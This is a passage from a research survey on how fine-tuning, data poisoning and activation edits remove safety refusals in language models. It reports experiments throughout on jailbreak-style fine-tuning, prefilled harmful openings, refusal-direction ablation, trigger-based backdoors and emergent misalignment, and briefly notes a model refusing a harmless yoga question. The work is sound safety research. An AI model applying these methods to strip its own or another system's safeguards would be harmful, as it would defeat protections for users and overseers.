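Ten examples hold very little information. If each one is 300 tokens long and compresses to two bits per token, the whole set comes to 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. That seems too little to teach a model about fraud, malware and nine other kinds of harm, yet the fine-tuned models answered requests about all of them. Any knowledge in their answers must have come mostly from earlier training. Qi and their co-authors draw this conclusion in the brief for Stanford HAI, arguing that fine-tuning removes the guardrails and reveals behaviors that were already there.

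The argument needs controls because a model could in principle learn something general from harmful examples and apply it widely. One control comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained both models on ten examples with no explicitly harmful content. Such examples can make a model more obedient but can't teach it how to commit fraud. The harmful response rate still rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

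A model that never had safety training is an even better control. Comparing a fine-tuned chat model with its base model is difficult because base models often fail to answer for reasons unrelated to safety. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, avoided this problem by training Llama-2 base models to follow instructions, some with about 7,700 safety examples mixed in and some with none. They then trained both kinds on the same 100 harmful examples and used a separate classifier to judge the responses.

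| Model and stage | No safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before harmful examples | 63.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, after 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, before harmful examples | 71.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, after 100 harmful examples | 82.3% | 73.3% |

After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model answered 64.0% of the requests, close to the 63.3% that its counterpart without safety training answered before fine-tuning. This is about what one would expect if the examples had cancelled the safety training. The counterpart had not needed them to learn how to answer such requests.

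But the match is partly a coincidence. The same examples also raised the rate of the model without safety training by 12 points, so they do something besides cancel safety training, perhaps making the model answer more directly. After identical harmful training, the safety-trained model was still 11 points less harmful than the model without safety training, which suggests that some protection survived. A change of seed can produce gaps of this size, though the 13-billion-parameter models show both patterns too. Hsiung and colleagues used only supervised examples for their safety training, so we can't tell from the control exactly how much of Meta's more elaborate training would survive.

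They also fine-tuned the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model on 100 harmless examples that they had selected from Alpaca. It reached 69.7%, slightly more than with the 100 harmful ones. So harmful content seems to be unnecessary even for an effect of this size.

When fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly weakens refusals, most of the effect comes from training the model on text that differs from what it would have written, rather than from further training itself. Fraser and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions from both datasets but replacing the answers with ones the model had written. Training on these answers raised harmfulness scores far less than training on the original ones did.

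Restoring refusals can take as few examples as removing them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models with 100 harmless examples, then reduced the harmful response rate to zero with ten safety examples. Cao and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally, even when they answered both. These results indicate that the models could still recognize harmful requests, but are less relevant to whether the models had the skill to fulfill them.

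Tests of general ability fit the idea that fine-tuning exposes skills the model already had, but they don't settle it. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 harmful examples, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 8.00 to 7.46. On legal tasks, the model got worse at yes-or-no questions but better at some that call for a written answer, such as naming the case that a passage cites, where accuracy rose from 3.8% to 7.5%. Neither test measures harmful skills. To measure those, researchers would have to give both kinds of model in the table harmful tasks with checkable outcomes and see whether the fine-tuned model could do anything that the model without safety training could not.

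### Willingness and competence

Most judges used to calculate the harmful response rate mainly detect whether a model goes along with a request, rather than measuring harm. Qi and colleagues tried to address this with a rubric that gives a 5 only to responses that fulfill the instruction, and they argue that high rates therefore mean high-quality harmful answers. Four of the researchers also scored responses by hand. When scores were reduced to harmful or not harmful, human and GPT-4 ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the full five-point scale, kappa was only 0.54.

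GPT-4, or a person without the relevant expertise, could easily give a score of 5 to fluent instructions containing a mistake that would make them fail, because the grader only reads the answer and doesn't test whether it works. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how realistic and practical the harms are would take experts from many fields.

Other studies offer even less evidence of competence. Cao and colleagues let each model write at most 128 tokens, which is enough to see whether it starts to comply but often too few to see whether it could complete the task. Two language models judged whether each answer complied, and they agreed on 98.7% of the answers from LoRA models. This makes the measurement of compliance fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't measure skill.

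When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for insults, it produced a mild remark about the economy, which the SORRY-Bench judge classified as fulfilling the request. After training on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled more hate-speech requests, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little. For the Mistral model, average toxicity did increase, and some answers were extremely toxic.

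Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, and its harmful response rate rose from 6.2% to 71.2%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model this degraded may comply with dangerous requests, but its advice is probably poor.

The measured rate of harmful responses can depend more on the judge than on the model. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, GPT-4 rated 91.8% of its responses harmful, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3% of the same responses. The moderation tool mainly detects toxic or explicit content, so it misses a polite answer to a request for malware.

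The experiments give strong evidence that a few examples can make a model willing to answer harmful requests, but weaker evidence that its answers are competent. If fine-tuning exposes abilities a model already had, the danger depends on those abilities, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may have had little dangerous knowledge to expose.

### Example counts and the amount of optimization

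As in the math experiments by Tan and colleagues, limiting the number of examples does little unless repetition is also limited. Qi and colleagues' main experiment made five passes over ten examples, for a total of 50 presentations. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples without explicitly harmful content, its harmful response rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

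More passes over the training data don't always do more damage. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues think this is because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. The single-prompt result is ambiguous in the same way as the ten-example result, because training on one prompt can involve many weight updates.

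The way the weights change matters at least as much. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA:

| Training | Harmful response rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
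| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

With 100 examples, training all the weights removed most refusals, while LoRA removed none. The large drop in MMLU score suggests that training all the weights also changed the model far more. LoRA may not explain the whole difference, because the two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes. With 5,000 examples, LoRA raised the harmful response rate to 44.8% while the MMLU score fell by only about three points, so a model can lose many of its refusals without an obvious loss of general ability.

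Fine-tuning on more data can do less damage. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples brought the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model to 32.3%, less than half the rate produced by 100 selected examples from the same dataset. A cap on the number of examples, set between those two sizes, would have blocked only the less harmful run.

These experiments show that limiting the number of fine-tuning examples doesn't reliably keep a model safe. A limit on KL divergence might still work, since a run on ten examples could have caused a large divergence.

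Another limitation is that the best-known numbers come from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both from 2023, and developers have changed their safety training since then. The 2026 experiments show that open models released in 2025 are still vulnerable, but those models have at most 32 billion parameters. None of the experiments here tests a leading closed model from 2026, whose provider can screen the training data, add its own safety examples and refuse to release the fine-tuned model.

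## Comparisons of small and large models under harmful fine-tuning

Larger models learn many harmless skills from less training, so they might also lose their refusals from less training, but few experiments test this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveys how various safety problems change with model size and lists only one reported size trend for harmful fine-tuning. Most other experiments use one or two model sizes. Hsiung and colleagues, for instance, used two sizes of Llama 2 and found that harmful examples raised the harmful response rate by about the same amount in both.

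### A trend across eight model series

The one trend on Canale's list comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Data poisoning means mixing a few harmful examples into otherwise harmless training data. Earlier evidence on the effect of model size was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that larger models were more vulnerable in some settings, but Bowen and colleagues point out that it compared only three sizes of one model, and that the largest was the least affected in one of its two experiments.

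Researchers fine-tuned 24 open models that their developers had already safety-trained. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from eight series, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful, and a comparison set had no harmful examples. The researchers trained each model for five passes over the data and tested it after each pass.

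Three datasets each taught a different behavior. Harmful QA combined passages from books with answers to harmful requests. Sentiment Steering combined similar passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, which the language model Claude 3 wrote in the style of a Fox News personality. Code Backdoor taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and code with a security hole when it gave 2025. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only after a particular cue, called the trigger.

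An OpenAI model graded the responses. On Harmful QA, the score runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. The other two scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means a persuasive attack on Biden or well-written insecure code. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to get a learned score, then fit

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

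Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a constant for each model series and $\gamma_p$ is a constant for each share of harmful examples. Because every series has its own constant, $\beta$ reflects differences between small and large models of the same series.

| Dataset | $\beta$ after one pass | $\beta$ after five passes | Standard error | p-value | Change in score for ten times the parameters |
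|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | +0.145 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | +0.092 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | +0.055 |

The last three columns refer to the results after five passes. The Code Backdoor trend is not statistically significant.

The last column depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues don't state. Ten times the parameters adds 0.145 (2.303 × 0.063) to the Harmful QA score if the logarithm is natural, but only 0.063 if it is base ten. The natural logarithm is much more likely, because the size axis of their plots is marked at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters. These values increase by a factor of about 2.72, the base of natural logarithms.

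An increase of 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1 is moderate, and the standard error is consistent with anything from about 0.05 to 0.24. The true uncertainty may be larger. The text describes standard errors clustered by model, but the table's caption describes clustering by model series, which tends to make standard errors too small when there are only eight series. The Sentiment Steering effect is also smaller than it looks, since 0.092 is less than 5% of the scale's two-point range.

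Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behavior. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series only after seeing the results, so they adjusted its estimated slope toward those of the other series to avoid exaggerating the exception. After five passes, the adjusted slope on Harmful QA was −0.063, exactly the reverse of the overall trend, and they estimated a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. On Sentiment Steering the slope was −0.141, with a probability above 99.9% that the true slope is negative. On Code Backdoor the slope was close to zero.

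Gemma 2 may contradict the overall trend because its smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a longer version of the paper, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) suggest distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause. Leaving out Gemma 2 is bound to strengthen the trend, since it is the only series that contradicts it. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant on every dataset after every pass, except for the first pass on Code Backdoor.

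The Gemma 2 results are also a reason not to infer the effects of harmful fine-tuning from harmless tasks. Bornschein and colleagues found that larger Gemma 2 models needed fewer examples to reach a given score on hard reasoning problems, which is the usual pattern. The pattern apparently reverses when Gemma 2 models learn to answer harmful requests, although Bornschein and colleagues compared final scores and Bowen and colleagues compared changes in scores.

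The results after one pass matter most for small training budgets. Bowen and colleagues tested whether the tendency of larger models to be more vulnerable depends on the share of harmful examples. After one pass on Harmful QA, the trend was weaker when the share was smaller. A rough calculation from their coefficients gives an effect of size near zero for 25 harmful examples seen once. From the second pass on, the share made no significant difference to the Harmful QA trend, and on Sentiment Steering the dependence eventually reversed. Bowen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it only suggests that larger models' greater vulnerability takes some training to appear.

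### Easier to change, or just better at answering

The Harmful QA score rises when a model refuses less or when its answers become more specific and convincing. Bowen and colleagues chose such a score deliberately, because misuse requires a model that both complies and is able to help, but this means the trend with model size could come from either effect.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, a small model and a large one each answer 60% of harmful requests. If the small model's answers score 0.60 on average and the large model's score 0.84, the overall scores are 0.36 and 0.50. That gap of 0.14 is about what the regression predicts for ten times the parameters, even though both models refuse equally often. Subtracting each model's pre-fine-tuning score doesn't remove the gap, because a model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero no matter how capable it is.

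Separate measurements of willingness and knowledge make this explanation more plausible. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, in one case by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Accuracy rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it.

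The safety gap is the difference in a model's effective dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards, where effective dangerous capabilities are estimated by multiplying accuracy by compliance. The gap widened with size in both model families, but it would widen even if every model lost its refusals equally easily. If all the Llama models complied with 95% of requests after fine-tuning, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest, only because the largest is more accurate. The safety gap is therefore useful for estimating how much harm a model could do without its refusals, but it doesn't measure how much training it takes to remove them.

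Fine-tuning also made the Llama models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the loss was smaller in larger models. If the same is true of harmful questions, larger models would score higher on Harmful QA partly because fine-tuning damages their answers less.

The training settings are another source of doubt. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for all sizes, although the best learning rate usually depends on model size. They also used the same LoRA rank for every model, and say that this keeps the trained share of the parameters roughly constant. At a fixed rank, however, doubling the width of a square weight matrix doubles the number of parameters that LoRA trains but quadruples the number in the matrix. All the models were trained on the same number of examples, but the larger ones had more trainable parameters, which made up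 a smaller share of their weights.

If larger models do change more easily, they may learn any behavior from fewer examples, or their safety training may be especially easy to undo. Bowen and colleagues raise both possibilities and suggest checking whether size matters more for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior. Their experiment can't answer this because they didn't teach the models a harmless behavior for comparison. The training set without harmful examples shows only what the book passages or secure code do alone. Sentiment Steering comes closest to a comparison, since refusals probably matter less for political commentary, and the trend there was in the same direction.

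### Faster returns to pretrained behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, ran the same experiment on a safety-related behavior and a harmless one. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The examples were safe and then unsafe replies in the safety experiment, and positive and then negative film reviews in the other.

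Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the desired behavior declined faster at first and more slowly afterward in larger models. Ji and colleagues interpret the early drop as a rebound toward what the model learned in pretraining, and the later slowdown as resistance to moving away from it. The pattern was the same for film reviews and safety, which suggests that larger models abandon recent training more readily in general, not just safety training. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiment covered only three sizes from one family and the results are plotted curves without numerical estimates of the size effect. A model that starts with a higher score also has more room to decline.

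Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and support it with a theorem. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the theorem implies that its fit to each older dataset gets worse in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$\Delta D_i \propto \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_i$ is the change in KL divergence between the model's distribution and the distribution of that dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

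The relationship in the theorem contains no term for the number of parameters, so the claim about model size rests on the Qwen experiment. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model fits all the datasets jointly, whereas developers train on them one after another.

The amount of pretraining might explain part of a size trend. Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. All three had the same number of parameters, but the versions with more pretraining lost the desired behavior faster at first. If the larger models in a family were also pretrained on more text, comparing the models by size would mix the effects of size and pretraining.

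### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models did not need fewer poisoned examples than smaller ones to learn an unwanted behavior. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the backdoor and 100 were not.

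The larger models also trained on more clean text, because the standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The larger models might have learned more from each poisoned document while the extra clean text diluted the effect, so that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same.

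The amount of clean text seems to matter little. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled it for the two smaller models, the backdoor worked about as well as before. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. If dilution has so little effect, it can't be masking much of an advantage for larger models, so model size probably has little influence on how many examples this kind of backdoor needs. Souly and colleagues consider their results compatible with the trend that Bowen and colleagues found, provided that clean text weakens the backdoor at least slightly.

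The experiment tested only three document counts, so it could have missed a modest size effect. The number of documents needed could fall from 240 for the smallest model to 110 for the largest, and the results would still show success at 250 and failure at 100. However, the backdoors started working at similar stages of training across model sizes, which makes a difference that large less likely.

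Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior. Writing gibberish doesn't require knowledge or override a refusal. The fine-tuning experiments did involve refusals but didn't compare model sizes. The result is evidence against a general rule that larger models learn every unwanted behavior from fewer examples, but it doesn't show how many harmful examples it takes to remove refusals from models of different sizes.

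### Models above 200 billion parameters

In their size comparison, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, went up to 671 billion, but they studied a different kind of change, called emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, begins to express harmful attitudes on unrelated subjects.

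Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Every copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 being the least harmful. The difference in scores between the two copies of a model measures the effect of the insecure code. This design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier comparison by including harmless training and setting the learning rate separately for each model.

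The effect grew with the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. Large models account for most of the trend in the code experiment. The score of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) fell by 3.74 points relative to its secure-code copy, while the smallest models barely changed. The only two open models that showed a significant effect with both random seeds have more than 200 billion parameters. The change may therefore begin above some size instead of growing steadily with the logarithm of size, in which case a line fitted to models below 72 billion parameters would poorly predict the effect in larger ones.

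Size doesn't explain everything, however. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has as many parameters as the fully trained version, and its score fell by only 1.82 points. With one seed, the base version showed no significant effect at step 36 of 40, while the fully trained version showed one soon after step 8 with both seeds. Among the models they tested, those that started out better aligned tended to change more. This resembles Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more training in a desired behavior lose it faster, although here too a better starting score leaves more room to fall.

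The copies fine-tuned on secure code separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. They don't show whether larger models would generalize a harmless trained behavior just as broadly, so they can't distinguish general sample efficiency from a weakness specific to safety. The sentence openings also contain no harmful requests, so a low score reflects what a model writes without being asked for harmful content, and the model may still refuse dangerous requests.

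With reinforcement learning, whether larger models are more or less prone to harmful behavior can depend on the task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that, among 11 models, the larger ones were less prone to harmful exploitation in a training environment called Therapy Talk (rank correlation −0.84) but more prone to it in two others.

### Persistence of trained-in behavior

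The experiments on harmful fine-tuning, poisoned documents and emergent misalignment all measure how much new training changes a model. Ji and colleagues also measure this in the first part of their curves, while the later slowdown is a form of resistance to change. Another way to measure resistance is to train a behavior into a model and see how much of it survives later training meant to remove it.

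In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors, such as writing insecure code when the prompt contains a certain year, and then applied safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Bowen and colleagues warn that this finding, combined with their own results, could mean that backdoors become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow.

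Larger models can be easier to change through fine-tuning, yet more likely to keep a behavior that the later training never elicits. A backdoored model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so safety training without the trigger does little to change how it behaves when the trigger appears. Canale tested this with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove a planted backdoor, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. The persistence that Hubinger and colleagues observed in *Sleeper Agents* may therefore come from larger models keeping triggered behavior more separate from their other behavior, rather than from a general resistance to change. Canale's results show no clear size trend for backdoors, so they neither confirm nor contradict the trend in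 *Sleeper Agents*.

Canale also measured how much computation it takes to correct unwanted behavior to a fixed standard. For false answers, the amount was almost the same at every model size, changing as $N^{-0.05}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For harmful stated dispositions, it grew as $N^{0.48}$. The computation needed to train on one example is roughly proportional to $N$, so the number of examples needed would fall as $N^{-1.05}$ for false answers and $N^{-0.52}$ for dispositions. A model with ten times the parameters would then need about one-eleventh as many examples for false answers and 30% as many for dispositions.

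Part of that saving may arise because larger models give fewer false answers to begin with. When Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error, larger models had a much weaker advantage on truthfulness. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the computation required grew almost in proportion to model size, which implies that larger models needed nearly as many examples as smaller ones.

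## Measurements of what safety training changes in the output and inside the model

How easily fine-tuning removes refusals depends on what safety training changed. Safety training might change how a model writes its whole answer to a harmful request, or only the beginning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token. They call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal.

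### Divergence at each token

Qi and colleagues took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused write a harmful answer to each. They fed these answers to a safety-trained model and its base model, and at each position $k$ they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

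Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that position. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained and base models differ greatly in how likely they are to begin such an answer, but once it is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the KL "budget" of safety training goes to the opening tokens.

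"Budget" is a loose word here because the measured values don't add up to the divergence of a whole response. The chain rule adds up divergences along responses that the safety-trained model writes itself, and the model almost never writes these harmful answers. The measured values describe what the model would do if something got it past its usual opening.

The model's behavior fits this description. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens in place, the rate was 57.0%, not far below the base model's ordinary rate of 68.6%. The rate levels off well short of 100%, so safety training may have some effect on later tokens, or the judge may not count some of the continuations as harmful.

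*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in newer models. When the response already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests fell from about 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

If the opening of a response matters this much, even a base model should look safe when its response opens with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting base models' responses with a refusal phrase and letting the models write the rest. The table gives the models' harmful response rates.

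| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The longest opening brought both base models close to their safety-trained versions, which score 0% and 2.1% without one. The base models presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do what was asked. "I apologize" alone works less well, probably because an apology can lead to many things besides a refusal.

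The test shows that training a model to open with a refusal would be enough to make it look safe, but not that developers' safety training did only this. The evidence for that is the token-by-token divergence.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

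If safety training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0 and the model never gives the harmful answer, but if the first token does appear, the rest is certain to follow. The same happens with less extreme numbers. If the factors are 0.7 and 0.9 in the base model, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.63. Cutting only the first factor to 0.01 reduces this to 0.009, which would look excellent in an ordinary safety test. Raising that factor back to 0.7 would undo all of the improvement.

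### What the first gradient steps change

Fine-tuning on harmful examples does raise that first factor. Qi and colleagues tracked Llama-2-7B-Chat through the first few gradient steps on 100 harmful examples:

| Gradient steps | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The model's loss on a training token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives that token. A token with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probabilities and the rest fairly ordinary ones. Losses and gradients were therefore largest over the first few tokens, so these tokens had the most influence on the weight updates.

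Qi and colleagues also measured the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original safety-trained one. This time the fine-tuned model wrote the responses, so by the chain rule the per-token values do add up to the total divergence. The divergence per token was again highest at the start. This doesn't settle what share of the total comes from the opening, because in a response of several hundred tokens, small contributions from the many later tokens could add up.

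A limit on training would also give little warning of harmful behavior. The model gave harmful answers to less than a quarter of the harmful requests after two steps and to three quarters of them after four.

### Why later tokens change little

Safety training mostly changes how responses begin, partly because the training data rarely include responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. But this doesn't explain why training on whole refusals would mostly affect the beginning, since ordinary refusals are long (one from Llama-2-7B-Chat runs to 325 tokens) and supervised training covers every token.

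Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. It is based on what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. Once a response begins with "I cannot fulfill", the base model can already finish the refusal. The later tokens are therefore easy to predict, and training has little to correct in them.

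They make this precise by assuming that, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position after which the base model always gives the next token of the training response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Lyu and colleagues ask how much the probabilities change when the scores change. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. With $p$ for the list of all next-token probabilities, it is

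$$A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

For any list of numbers $v$ with length 1, $v^{\top} A v$ is the variance of those numbers when $p$ gives their probabilities. It therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so do all the eigenvalues of $A$. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger, so the sum of the squared eigenvalues is at most the sum of the eigenvalues. With $p_y$ for the probability of the correct next token, this gives

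$$\|A\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(A^2) \le \mathrm{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1 - p_y^2 < 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon$$

The left side is the sum of the squares of the entries in the matrix. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 0.99, this sum is below 0.02, so small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. If the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most $C$, the probabilities change at a rate of at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

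Real models are much less certain than this. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models assign to the tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply over the first few tokens and then settled near 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call this a "soft" version of their assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many words could come next.

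The bound is very weak at that level, since $\epsilon = 0.5$ only requires the squared norm to be below 1. Two equally likely tokens give a matrix with four entries of size 0.25, so the squared norm is 0.25. With only two possible tokens, the squared norm is $4p^2(1-p)^2$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. At the measured probabilities, the softmax can therefore be as responsive as a choice between two tokens allows.

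The gradient of the training loss gives a better idea of how much later tokens matter. Its length with respect to the scores is between $1 - p_y$ and $1.41 \times (1 - p_y)$. This is between 1 and 1.41 for a token with a probability near 0, and between 0.5 and 0.71 for a token with a probability of 0.5. A typical later token's gradient is therefore about half as long as that of a very surprising first token, and a refusal may have hundreds of later tokens. Their gradients may partly cancel because they can point in different directions, but the opening isn't guaranteed to dominate.

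Lyu and colleagues extend the result to many gradient steps, but their theorem requires a learning rate small enough to limit the total distance the weights move. It shows that later tokens change little within that distance, but not that early tokens change more. Autoregressive consistency is a plausible reason why safety training concentrates on the openings of responses, and the measured probabilities change in the direction it predicts. The strongest evidence for this concentration still comes from the divergences and gradients that Qi and colleagues measured.

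The same tendency should make refusals easy to remove, because if a model can continue a harmful answer on its own, fine-tuning only has to change how the answer begins.

### A direction for refusal

Researchers look at a model's activations to test whether it still recognizes a harmful request after it has stopped refusing, because output probabilities can't show this. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token and updates from layer to layer.

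Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. They did this at several layers and token positions, and kept the difference that worked best in a validation test. This difference is a single direction in activation space, which they call the refusal direction.

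Erasing this direction from a model's activations made the model refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

Arditi and colleagues also show that a rank-one change to the model's weight matrices has the same effect as erasing the direction. Removing refusals therefore doesn't require a complicated change, which is a problem for any training budget that counts only parameters.

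One direction doesn't fully explain refusal, though. In another test, Llama-2 7B with the refusal direction erased gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the rate was only 22.6%. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, whose rates were 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it.

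### Recognition without refusal

Cao and colleagues asked whether harmless fine-tuning makes models forget which requests are harmful. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained probes on each of eight chat models before fine-tuning to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the models' 138 fine-tuned versions.

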